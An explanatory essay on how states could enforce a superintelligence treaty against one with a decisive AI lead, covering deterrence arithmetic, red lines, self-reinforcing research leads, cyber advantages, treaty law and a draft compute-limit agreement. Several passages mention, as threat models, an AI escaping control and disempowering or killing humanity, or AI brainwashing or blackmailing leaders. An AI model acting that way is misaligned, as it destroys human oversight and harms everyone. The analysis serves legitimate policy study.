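# Enforcing an AI treaty against a state with a decisive AI lead

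## What would the remaining parties be enforcing, and what makes a threat work?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A treaty on it would be an agreement among states about whether anyone may build such systems and who decides how to use them. International law has no police force of its own, so when a state breaks a treaty, enforcement falls mostly to the other parties. They can cut off trade with the offender, withhold goods it needs, form an alliance against it or threaten it with force. These measures are most likely to work against a state that needs the others more than they need it. A superintelligence treaty might have to work against a state that needs the others less. The state that breaks or leaves the treaty (the leading state) could have the most capable AI, and the states that stay in (the remaining parties) could be falling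 further behind every month.

### US–China diplomacy in 2026

No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted texts for one. It would mean little without the United States and China, which have so far agreed only to talks and statements of principle. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Beijing meeting produced an agreement to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

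At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the steps as useful but the summit as falling short of a major breakthrough. Some commentators likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

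The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China covers AI in general, not just AI that surpasses humans. The Chinese State Council calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both names.

The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to a statement by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according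 to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two presidents differed on wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They also joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in a "peace declaration", which Putin said would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

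This provides little basis for a treaty. The incident channel lets each side ask the other what is happening, but as the governments have described it, it includes no right of inspection. The military understanding covers the use of AI in war, so a government could honour it fully while building a superintelligence. The two countries are also still competing. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

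### Not building, and sharing afterwards

A treaty could contain either or both of two promises. The first is not to build superintelligence, at least until some agreed condition holds. The second is that any state that has superintelligence will share the power it confers, or will settle the large questions about its use jointly with the other parties. These questions might include how to divide the new wealth, which weapons to allow, and whether to build something more capable still.

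For enforcement, the important difference between the two promises is when each must be kept. A state breaks the promise not to build by diverting chips, filling a data centre or running a large training project. These physical steps take time and leave traces. Until the project succeeds, the state also depends on the rest of the world roughly as much as before, so the remaining parties can respond while their pressure is still effective.

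The promise to share has to be kept only once superintelligence exists, so until then a government that privately intends to keep everything has not broken its word. If one state then has superintelligence and nobody else has anything close, the remaining parties must enforce the promise against a state that may already be able to defeat them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers this problem with the United States as the leader and China as its rival. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, because the normal mechanisms of international pressure would no longer apply.

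The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a rough parallel. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all the parties, including those that already had the weapons, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the United States and Russia each still hold more than 5,000 warheads, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), and their last arms pact, New START, expired in February 2026. The AI case is harder because the nuclear powers check one another, while a lone holder of superintelligence might face no check.

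A promise to share is hard to enforce when one state has a wide lead, but it could work if the gap in capability were narrow. Delaney stresses that no fixed threshold guarantees victory to the first state that crosses it, and that the outcome depends on the size of the gap. If several states reached superintelligence within a few weeks of one another, each would keep some power to retaliate, and a sharing agreement among them would be about as enforceable as arms control between rough equals.

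### Decisive and overwhelming advantage

The widest kind of gap is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the debate about AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination of the world. A state with this advantage could prevail over all the other states together. A small head start could grow into such a lead if one state automated AI research before the others, so that its AI systems did most of the work of building better ones.

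A state with a decisive advantage has almost no chance of losing, but winning could still do it serious harm. Delaney therefore distinguishes a stronger condition, an overwhelming strategic advantage, whose holder can achieve its aims with negligible harm to itself.

Nuclear weapons show how a state could be able to win a war without being able to protect itself from severe damage. China has more than 600 warheads, The Brandon Sun reports. Suppose a leading state's AI let it find and disable 95 per cent of them before launch, and win any war that followed. Thirty warheads would remain. If it disabled 99 per cent, six would remain, or fifty from a Russian stockpile of 5,000. The leading state would still win, but it might lose several of its largest cities, and its government would know this beforehand. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable so many, because nuclear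 command systems can run with no connection to outside networks, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt. Delaney takes that as a reason to think a decisive advantage is less likely.

Even a state that was sure of winning a confrontation might hold back, because it would have to divert resources from its own economic growth, which by then might be very fast, and would lose potential gains from trade.

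The remaining parties can still threaten a state whose advantage is decisive but not overwhelming. They cannot win a conflict with it, but they can inflict losses on it, and a government that wants to avoid those losses may prefer to bargain. If the advantage is overwhelming, they cannot inflict such losses and have nothing left to threaten.

### When a threat works

The reasoning fits into a short formula. Let *G* be what the leading state gains by breaking the treaty, compared with keeping it. Let *H* be the harm it would suffer from punishment, in the same units, and let *p* be the chance, as its government sees it, that punishment will come. A government that weighs expected costs against gains complies if

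*p* × *H* > *G*.

A second condition is that the enforcers will act only if punishing the breach would leave them better off than tolerating it. The two conditions are connected because the leading state can work out the enforcers' incentives as well as its own. A threat is credible when its target expects that the threatener would still prefer to carry it out when the time came. If punishing the breach would plainly leave the enforcers worse off than tolerating it, the target will set *p* close to zero, however large *H* is.

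In an invented example, one point is one per cent of the leading state's yearly output. A breach would gain that state 20 points, and full punishment would cost it 50. The remaining parties have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a breach and, if they detect it, a 75 per cent chance of acting, so *p* is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. The expected punishment is 0.6 × 50, or 30 points, which exceeds the gain of 20, so the leading state complies. The threat is also credible, because the remaining parties would lose 10 points by acting and 25 by tolerating the breach.

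An AI lead can then work on each term:

- *H* falls if the leading state's AI can supply things it used to buy abroad, or can blunt an attack.
- *G* rises because the prize grows, from a commercial edge towards lasting military dominance.
- *p* falls if the forbidden work becomes easier to hide, or takes so little time that the others find out too late.
- The enforcers' costs rise if the leading state can retaliate with better weapons and cyberattacks, or if their own economies have come to rely on its AI.

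The table makes modest changes to the leading state's side of the calculation. It lowers *p* by cutting the chance of detection from 80 per cent to about 67.

| Case | *p* | *H* | *G* | *p* × *H* | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lead | 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Punishment hurts less | 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| Breach is harder to detect | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Prize is larger | 0.6 | 50 | 24 | 30 | Yes |
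| All three together | 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 20 | No |

The treaty breaks only because the changes combine, so an observer who checked only whether sanctions still hurt, or only whether inspectors could still see the data centres, would have concluded that it was holding. Also, because *p* cannot exceed 1, a punishment worth 50 points cannot outweigh a prize worth 60, even when punishment is certain.

A growing AI lead can make the enforcers either less or more willing to act. It can make them less willing by exposing them to worse retaliation. If the harm they expect from acting rises from 10 points to 30, while a breach still harms them by 25, they won't act and the threat fails. But a growing lead also makes a breach more harmful to tolerate. A state that expects to lose its independence will accept large risks to keep it, as Delaney argues of China. Suppose that the harm from a breach rises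 to 60 points. Acting is then worthwhile if it has a better than even chance of reversing the breach. At even odds, it prevents an expected loss of 30 points, equal to the harm from acting. With one chance in five, it prevents a loss of only 12, and acting is a mistake. So the remaining parties may become more willing to act as the lead grows, until they no longer believe that action would achieve anything.

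A government's estimate of *G* depends on what it believes about the technology. If it thinks a superintelligence might escape control and disempower everyone, including its makers, its estimate falls and may become negative. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Governments that share this view would need little policing. The formula matters for a government that does not share it, or that shared it when signing the treaty but has since become confident that it can control its systems.

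The remaining parties can also deter a state without threatening to hurt it, by making its project likely to fail. This is deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens a penalty that would leave the offender worse off even if its project succeeded. The standard example is economic sanctions in answer to a military attack. Denial can be combined with punishment. If withheld chips halve the chance of success, a prize of 20 points is worth only 10 in expectation, and a smaller punishment is enough to deter the state. Credible denial tends to be steadier than punishment and less likely to escalate. But it must come close to guaranteeing failure, because a state that expects only a delay may accept it.

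It is easier to make a threat work before a breach than after one. Deterrence is the use of threats to prevent an act, and compellence is their use to make a state stop or undo an act it has already begun. Compellence is harder because the state's government has to give up something it holds and be seen giving it up. To enforce the promise to share, the remaining parties would be attempting compellence almost from the start.

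### A checklist for deterrence

The formula leaves out much of what has to go right before *p* is more than a guess. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* supplies a fuller test. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, and the essay gives its author's own views. MAIM stands for "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which rival powers would hold back from superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's projects. The essay draws on the general literature on deterrence, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, and arrives at seven conditions:

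1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring side can monitor the red line.
3. It can explain clearly where the red line lies.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is believable.
5. So is its will to carry out the threat.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain from the action.
7. The state under threat responds to costs and benefits.

The essay's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The implied red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which would be hard to miss. The United States is deliberately vague about its response, but the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic consequences.

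AI development has no such moment. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's essay argues that this is about as late as anyone could react, since little separates permitted work on software from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A state could also edge forward in steps too small to justify a response. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government relying on spies knows even less. Inspections would help, but the MAIM proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them, and that threat works only if the deterring side can already monitor the red line.

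Delaney thinks a vague red line can still deter. No Russian pilot knows exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot, and Russia is probably more careful as a result. Rivals can also show each other where their lines are by escalating gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. This does more to make a line clear than to make it possible for outsiders to monitor. Gradual escalation also takes time, which the remaining parties may not have.

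For a threat to work, the state under threat must respond to what it stands to gain or lose, but it need not be perfectly rational. A cautious leadership might hold back if it thought it would probably lose a huge investment to sabotage, even when the expected value favoured a gamble. But a government convinced that a rival is about to achieve permanent dominance may, out of fear, take risks it would refuse in any other matter. Deep uncertainty about the technology strengthens both reactions.

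MIRI's essay concludes that the red line should move back to chipmaking or to the concentration of computing power in data centres, even though this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The promise not to build can use such a line, because large data centres are physical objects that outsiders can act against before the dangerous system exists. The promise to share has no comparable early line. A leading state could consult the others at length and then do as it pleased, without any particular meeting at which it clearly broke the promise. Even if the remaining parties agreed on what counted as a breach, they would need a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of deciding alone, and the ability to impose it on a state that already had superintelligence.

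## How far could an AI lead free a state from outside pressure?

A leading state would be immune from outside pressure if nothing the remaining parties could do would outweigh what it gained by ignoring them. A lead may protect it from some kinds of pressure but not others. For example, a state that can win any battle may still depend on foreign chipmaking machines, and even full self-sufficiency may not protect it from sabotage. Some writers nevertheless expect immunity to follow almost automatically from building superintelligence first. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on the race between the United States and China, treats a decisive economic and military advantage as certain.

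An AI lead could make a state immune to outside pressure by widening until nobody can catch up, making the state's armed forces unbeatable, letting the state break into everyone else's networks, or giving it influence over other countries' politics. Much of the literature discusses these possibilities in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

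### A lead that widens itself

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) makes the fullest argument for immunity from outside pressure. It models what states would do if no international agreement stopped the development of dangerous AI. The model contains no treaty, but states would be in much the same position if the leading state broke one.

The argument starts from automated AI research. While people still do some of the work that progress depends on, a state that is behind can catch up if it has more talent or better ideas. Once AI does nearly all of that work, progress depends mainly on how good a state's best AI is at AI research. The state with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. Better AI helps with weapons, intelligence and everything else of strategic value, so the authors expect this lead to eventually become an overwhelming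 military advantage.

The race then ends in one of three ways: the leader wins permanent dominance, its rivals attack while they still can, or somebody loses control of an AI system and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. Whether the rivals attack depends on how much they know about the leader's progress. If progress is predictable, or the leader fails to hide its programme, they will realise at some point that they are about to lose and have one last chance to act. Inspections good enough to reveal a breach of the treaty would also show the rivals that they had little time left, which could prompt them to attack.

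Amadori and colleagues think that states below superpower rank could do little about any of this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding what its AI industry needs, but the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years. Most middle powers could only side with one superpower and hope for a good outcome, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For that to succeed, the patron would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a great war, and even then nothing would oblige it to respect its ally's independence.

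The claim that the lead can only grow is the one to test. It holds if the leader makes new advances faster than its rivals can copy the old ones. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower whose technology differs in quality by some ratio. Let *x* be the logarithm of that ratio. Leaving aside the leader's initial head start and what it learns by putting its AI to use, *x* changes at the yearly rate

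d*x*/d*t* = *λx*.

If *λ* is negative, the follower catches up as ideas spread, and if it is positive, the lead compounds. Sytsma tries values from −0.30 to 0.50. The table applies the equation to a leader whose technology starts twice as good as the follower's.

| *λ* | Leader's technology after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1.8 times as good | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
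| 0.5 | 3.1 times | 22 times |

For the highest value of *λ*, Sytsma assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, that this makes its software progress four times as fast, and that half of that progress counts towards the overall quality of its AI. For simplicity, Sytsma also assumes that a quarter of the extra speed survives as a lasting gap after the follower has imitated what it can. Software progress already runs at about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, so *λ* is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which the report rounds down. If only a twentieth of the extra speed survived, *λ* would be about 0.1, and after three years the leader would be 2.5 times as good instead of 22 times.

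Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values, and the follower caught up in about a fifth of them. When the lead reinforced itself and grew into a hundredfold gap in national income, the gap took about ten years on average to develop. These proportions depend on the ranges chosen, and five-eighths of the range for *λ* is positive, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma also warns that such an economic lead does not imply the power to coerce anyone.

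The simulations are more useful for judging when to act. In one set, the follower imposed strong restrictions on chips and infrastructure once the leader's income was five times its own. When the lead was self-reinforcing, these late restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in only 11.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent if the follower acted early. They prevented it in 92.8 per cent of cases when the lead was not self-reinforcing.

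A widening research lead weakens every kind of pressure, but only indirectly. It does not by itself block sanctions or stop missiles, but it makes the other advantages easier to acquire and leaves less time for anyone to respond.

### Copying and theft

Delaney considers the size of the gap more important than any threshold. That size depends largely on how much of the lead remains after rivals copy what they can. It also depends on how fast systems are improving, since a three-month lead is small if progress is slow and may be enormous if it is fast. According to *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the value of a narrow lead similarly depends on whether progress continues all the way to superintelligence and on how hard it is to catch up.

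There is some reason to expect copying to work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls that limited its access to chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND's short summary of Sytsma's work of the same name, warns, however, that catching up in capability is different from catching up economically. Theft could be even quicker, because a trained model is a file, and a spy who copies it gets the finished system without paying for the training. If that system can do AI research, it also speeds up the thief's own research.

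But whoever steals a model still needs computing power to run it. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. At that ratio, American companies could run five copies of a stolen model for every one that ran in China, so theft would close the gap in quality at once but not the gap in how many copies each country could run.

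Downloading an openly published model is easier than stealing a closed one, but that option may not last. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If neither superpower releases its best models openly, the states behind them will find it harder to keep up.

AGI could also reduce a superpower's influence. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence.

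### Military superiority

A state has to turn an AI lead into weapons before the lead can defeat threats of force, and that takes longer than improving software, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and Perry World House. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories and production lines, and then the armed forces would have to learn to use it. At each stage, people and departments with different interests would have to settle thousands of small decisions. Fearon doesn't estimate the delay, but for comparison, Sytsma allows 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory. Automated factories might be quicker, but somebody would have to build the first ones with existing tools.

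War also gives the other side strong reason to adapt. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that because commanders learn to avoid being predictable, even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. Fearon gives the extreme case of a general who decides where to attack by tossing a coin in private, whose plan no machine can guess. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived their opponents about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. A superior mind might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

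The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies adapt. Both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting, and any weapon that works well soon becomes a target. Weisiger concludes that an army built around AI would need constant resupply, so its factories' output would limit what it could do.

These examples come from wars between at least roughly comparable opponents. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between armies that had absorbed it and armies that had not, and compares this to the fate of an unprepared army in the Iraq War. If the leading state's AI were far enough ahead, the remaining parties might be closer to Iraq's position than to Ukraine's. Fearon also concedes that he is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail a rival's leaders. But he thinks policy has to assume that AI's powers are limited, since unlimited powers would make any plan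 pointless.

Both writers mainly ask whether a leader could dominate other states. A state that has broken a treaty may only want to be left alone, which is much easier to achieve. Fearon points out that the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet has had no noticeable success in making it stop developing nuclear weapons. The same example shows that a small, poor state can withstand pressure from much stronger ones. The United States or China would be in a far better position to resist, even without an AI lead.

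A government can also be wrong about its own strength. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A government that wrongly thought itself immune to outside pressure might break the treaty and discover only afterwards how much harm that pressure could do.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those four years it could not dictate to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Soviet-backed communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade continued until May 1949, and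 an airlift kept the city supplied.

One reason was that the United States had the atomic bomb long before it had a large arsenal. It had about nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948. Soviet armies in central Europe could have moved west in reply to an attack, and few Americans wanted another war. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over Czechoslovakia would have been hard to believe.

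The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. The CIA had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in 1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed details of its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy.

Only some of this carries over to AI. An AI lead would also take time to become usable force, and spies would certainly try to steal the technology. But AI that does AI research, unlike the bomb, could design its own successor and extend the lead while the rival was still copying. The bomb was also of little use for anything short of mass destruction, and Washington had no way to stop the Soviet project without starting a war. A state with superior AI might be able to slow its rivals' projects quietly by sabotaging their software, which would give it threats it could plausibly carry out.

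Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly, if AI somehow produced one, would let its holder win everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to expect that a leading state would not get its way everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that other states could coerce it. No country could have forced the United States to give up its bombs in 1947, at least as much because of its distance from its rivals and its undamaged economy as because of the bombs.

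### Cyber and intelligence superiority

The leading state could use a lead in cyberattack and spying much sooner than a military one, because it would need no new factories. Its AI would have to find flaws in other countries' systems before their owners repaired them. The state could then read the remaining parties' plans, learn which of them were wavering and disrupt their preparations against it. This would help most against a coalition, whose members have to consult one another and keep their plans secret. It would do little to reduce the effects of an embargo already in force.

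Such access has limits, and Weisiger points out that AI offers no reliable way into critical systems that are air-gapped, or physically disconnected from outside networks. Cyberattacks have done real damage, but they have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every incentive to use its full cyber capabilities.

An announcement in December 2026 gives some idea of how exclusive such a lead might be. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

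Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how serious the weaknesses are, and official descriptions differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices of 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, reported no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the agency, writing alone in the other, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information.

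For some time, two companies and at least one government knew of weaknesses that most of the world did not know about. The American government chose to issue a warning, but a state preparing to break a treaty might have kept quiet. If the weaknesses had let that state read protected messages, it could have followed its opponents' planning in real time. It could also have kept decoding messages recorded earlier, even after its opponents changed their encryption.

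The same episode suggests that the advantage would be temporary. If two companies could make such discoveries separately, a third might too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones. Still, both companies are American, so the episode is better evidence of how closely companies follow one another than of how closely countries do.

A defence also existed before the companies' announcement, because the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. An attacker could exploit the weaknesses until its targets had also switched, which could take a slow-moving government a long time.

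It was also private companies that found the weaknesses, and a government may not control what its companies know. Segal notes that the firms that build the strongest models hold most of the insight into them. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A leading state might have to persuade or coerce its own companies before it could use their discoveries against anyone else.

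### Political influence abroad

The leading state could also try to stop other governments from wanting to punish it. Amadori and colleagues warn that AI could mass-produce manipulative material tailored to small groups of people, and that democracies would be especially vulnerable because they depend on public debate.

Weisiger argues that no message, however well worded, will persuade officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and that people who suspect a message is AI propaganda may become more hostile to the country behind it. He is probably right about surrendering territory or accepting a foreign ruler. But enforcing a treaty against a distant state is a less obvious interest, and it requires many governments to make sacrifices at the same time. Fearon expects AI to make it easier to spread distrust and so weaken a society's ability to act together. A leading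 state might only need to delay a vote on sanctions in two or three important countries, which would not require convincing anyone that it was right.

Propaganda can begin at once, but it may not change a government's policy until the next election. Economic dependence would build more slowly and could be harder to reverse. Amadori and colleagues argue that a country would lose much of its diplomatic leverage if companies from the leading state automated much of its economy. Segal adds that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute. Before voting for sanctions, a government that depended on those companies would have to consider whether its hospitals and banks could keep running.

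Some countries already want their own AI systems to reduce their dependence on the United States and China, although Segal doubts that many can afford them. He also warns that if Washington oversteps or politicises its relations with American AI companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. Similarly, a leading state that used its AI to punish one customer might win that dispute, but it would give its other customers a reason to look for another supplier, if one still existed.

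## What would the remaining parties be entitled to do?

The penalties the remaining parties would be entitled to impose would depend on whether the leading state had broken the treaty or lawfully left it. A state that leaves under the treaty's rules has not breached it, so several of the usual responses would be unlawful.

### Breach

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general rules. China is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though American governments accept much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

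Article 60 covers material breach. A state commits one if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Training a forbidden AI system would qualify, while filing an inventory of chips a week late probably would not. When a treaty has many parties, a material breach gives the others three options:

- If they all agree, they can suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among everyone.
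- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any party can suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The last option fits an AI treaty well, because a promise not to build superintelligence is much harder to keep once a rival is building it. But every option only releases states from their own promises. That is useful to a close rival, which could restart its own programme. A state that is years behind would be allowed to build superintelligence but unable to do it. If several states used that permission to start projects, there would be more dangerous projects.

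The procedure is also slow. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait three months, although the Convention makes an exception for special urgency. If any party objects, they must all look for a peaceful settlement. Under Article 45, a government that learns of a breach but carries on as if the treaty were intact can lose the right to invoke that breach. An AI treaty would need to replace these rules with its own, which the Convention allows.

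### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is lawful because it responds to another state's earlier breach. A state might, for example, suspend the offender's rights under a trade agreement. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the limits in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, not to punish it. It must be proportionate to the injury and reversible where possible, and it must end when the offender complies. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights. It may not use force.

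These limits allow severe economic pressure, since the injury from a secret superintelligence project would be very large. The Commission also treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes everyone's position, so a distant state could act just as a neighbour could.

States don't need this justification for acts that are already lawful, such as refusing visas, ending aid or declining to sell chips that no agreement obliges them to sell.

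### Lawful exit

Many arms treaties let a party leave. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal if a state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice.

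Once the exit takes effect, the state no longer has to comply with the treaty. It still has any duties that exist independently of the treaty, but no general rule of international law forbids building superintelligence. It also remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left, so evidence of earlier cheating would still be useful.

| Response | After a breach | After a lawful exit |
|---|---|---|
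| Refuse visas, aid or sales that no agreement promises | Lawful | Lawful |
| Suspend rights promised in other treaties | Lawful as a countermeasure | Lawful only if those treaties allow it, for example on security grounds |
| Demand that the state stop and repair the harm | Lawful | Only for breaches before it left |
| Seek binding sanctions from the Security Council | Possible | Possible |
| Use force | Only in self-defence or with the Council's authority | Only in self-defence or with the Council's authority |

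A well-advised leading state would therefore give notice of withdrawal and wait three months before starting the forbidden work. The Security Council could still impose sanctions, as it did on North Korea after that country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and China can each veto sanctions on themselves.

### Striking first

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, subject to the same veto, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

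Training an AI system is not an armed attack, so a government that bombed a data centre would have to claim a right to act before an attack occurred. Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and reject any such right. Others accept it when an attack is imminent. They cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, told Britain that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

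Striking at a danger that might mature years later has much less support. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop it from producing material for weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. In 2004 a panel advising the UN secretary-general accepted self-defence against imminent attacks but said states should take more distant threats to the Council.

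Supporters of a strike on a superintelligence project could argue that imminence matters mainly because it shows there will be no later chance to act. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states consider, among other things, whether they would have another opportunity to defend themselves effectively. He was writing about terrorist groups, but the same reasoning applies to a project whose success would leave its rivals defenceless.

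But this argument applies to almost any rival's advance, and the leading state could use it to justify attacking states that were preparing to attack it. The argument also depends on a disputed prediction. If a system were likely to escape control and kill people everywhere, the harm would be worse than most wars, yet no government would have decided to attack anyone. Existing law has no settled answer for that case, and a government that struck would be relying on other states to accept a new one.

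### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI try to settle many of these questions in advance. Their draft covers the promise not to build but contains no promise to share.

The draft sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state must report the training beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Existing models may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. The ceiling is low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, would have exceeded it, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

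Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone cheating would need many more chips or a long time.

Numerical limits also make a breach easier to prove. The draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond them is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove the other government's intent. But the limits become less effective as better methods get more from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵. They therefore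 restrict research as well, which is harder for outsiders to check than a data centre.

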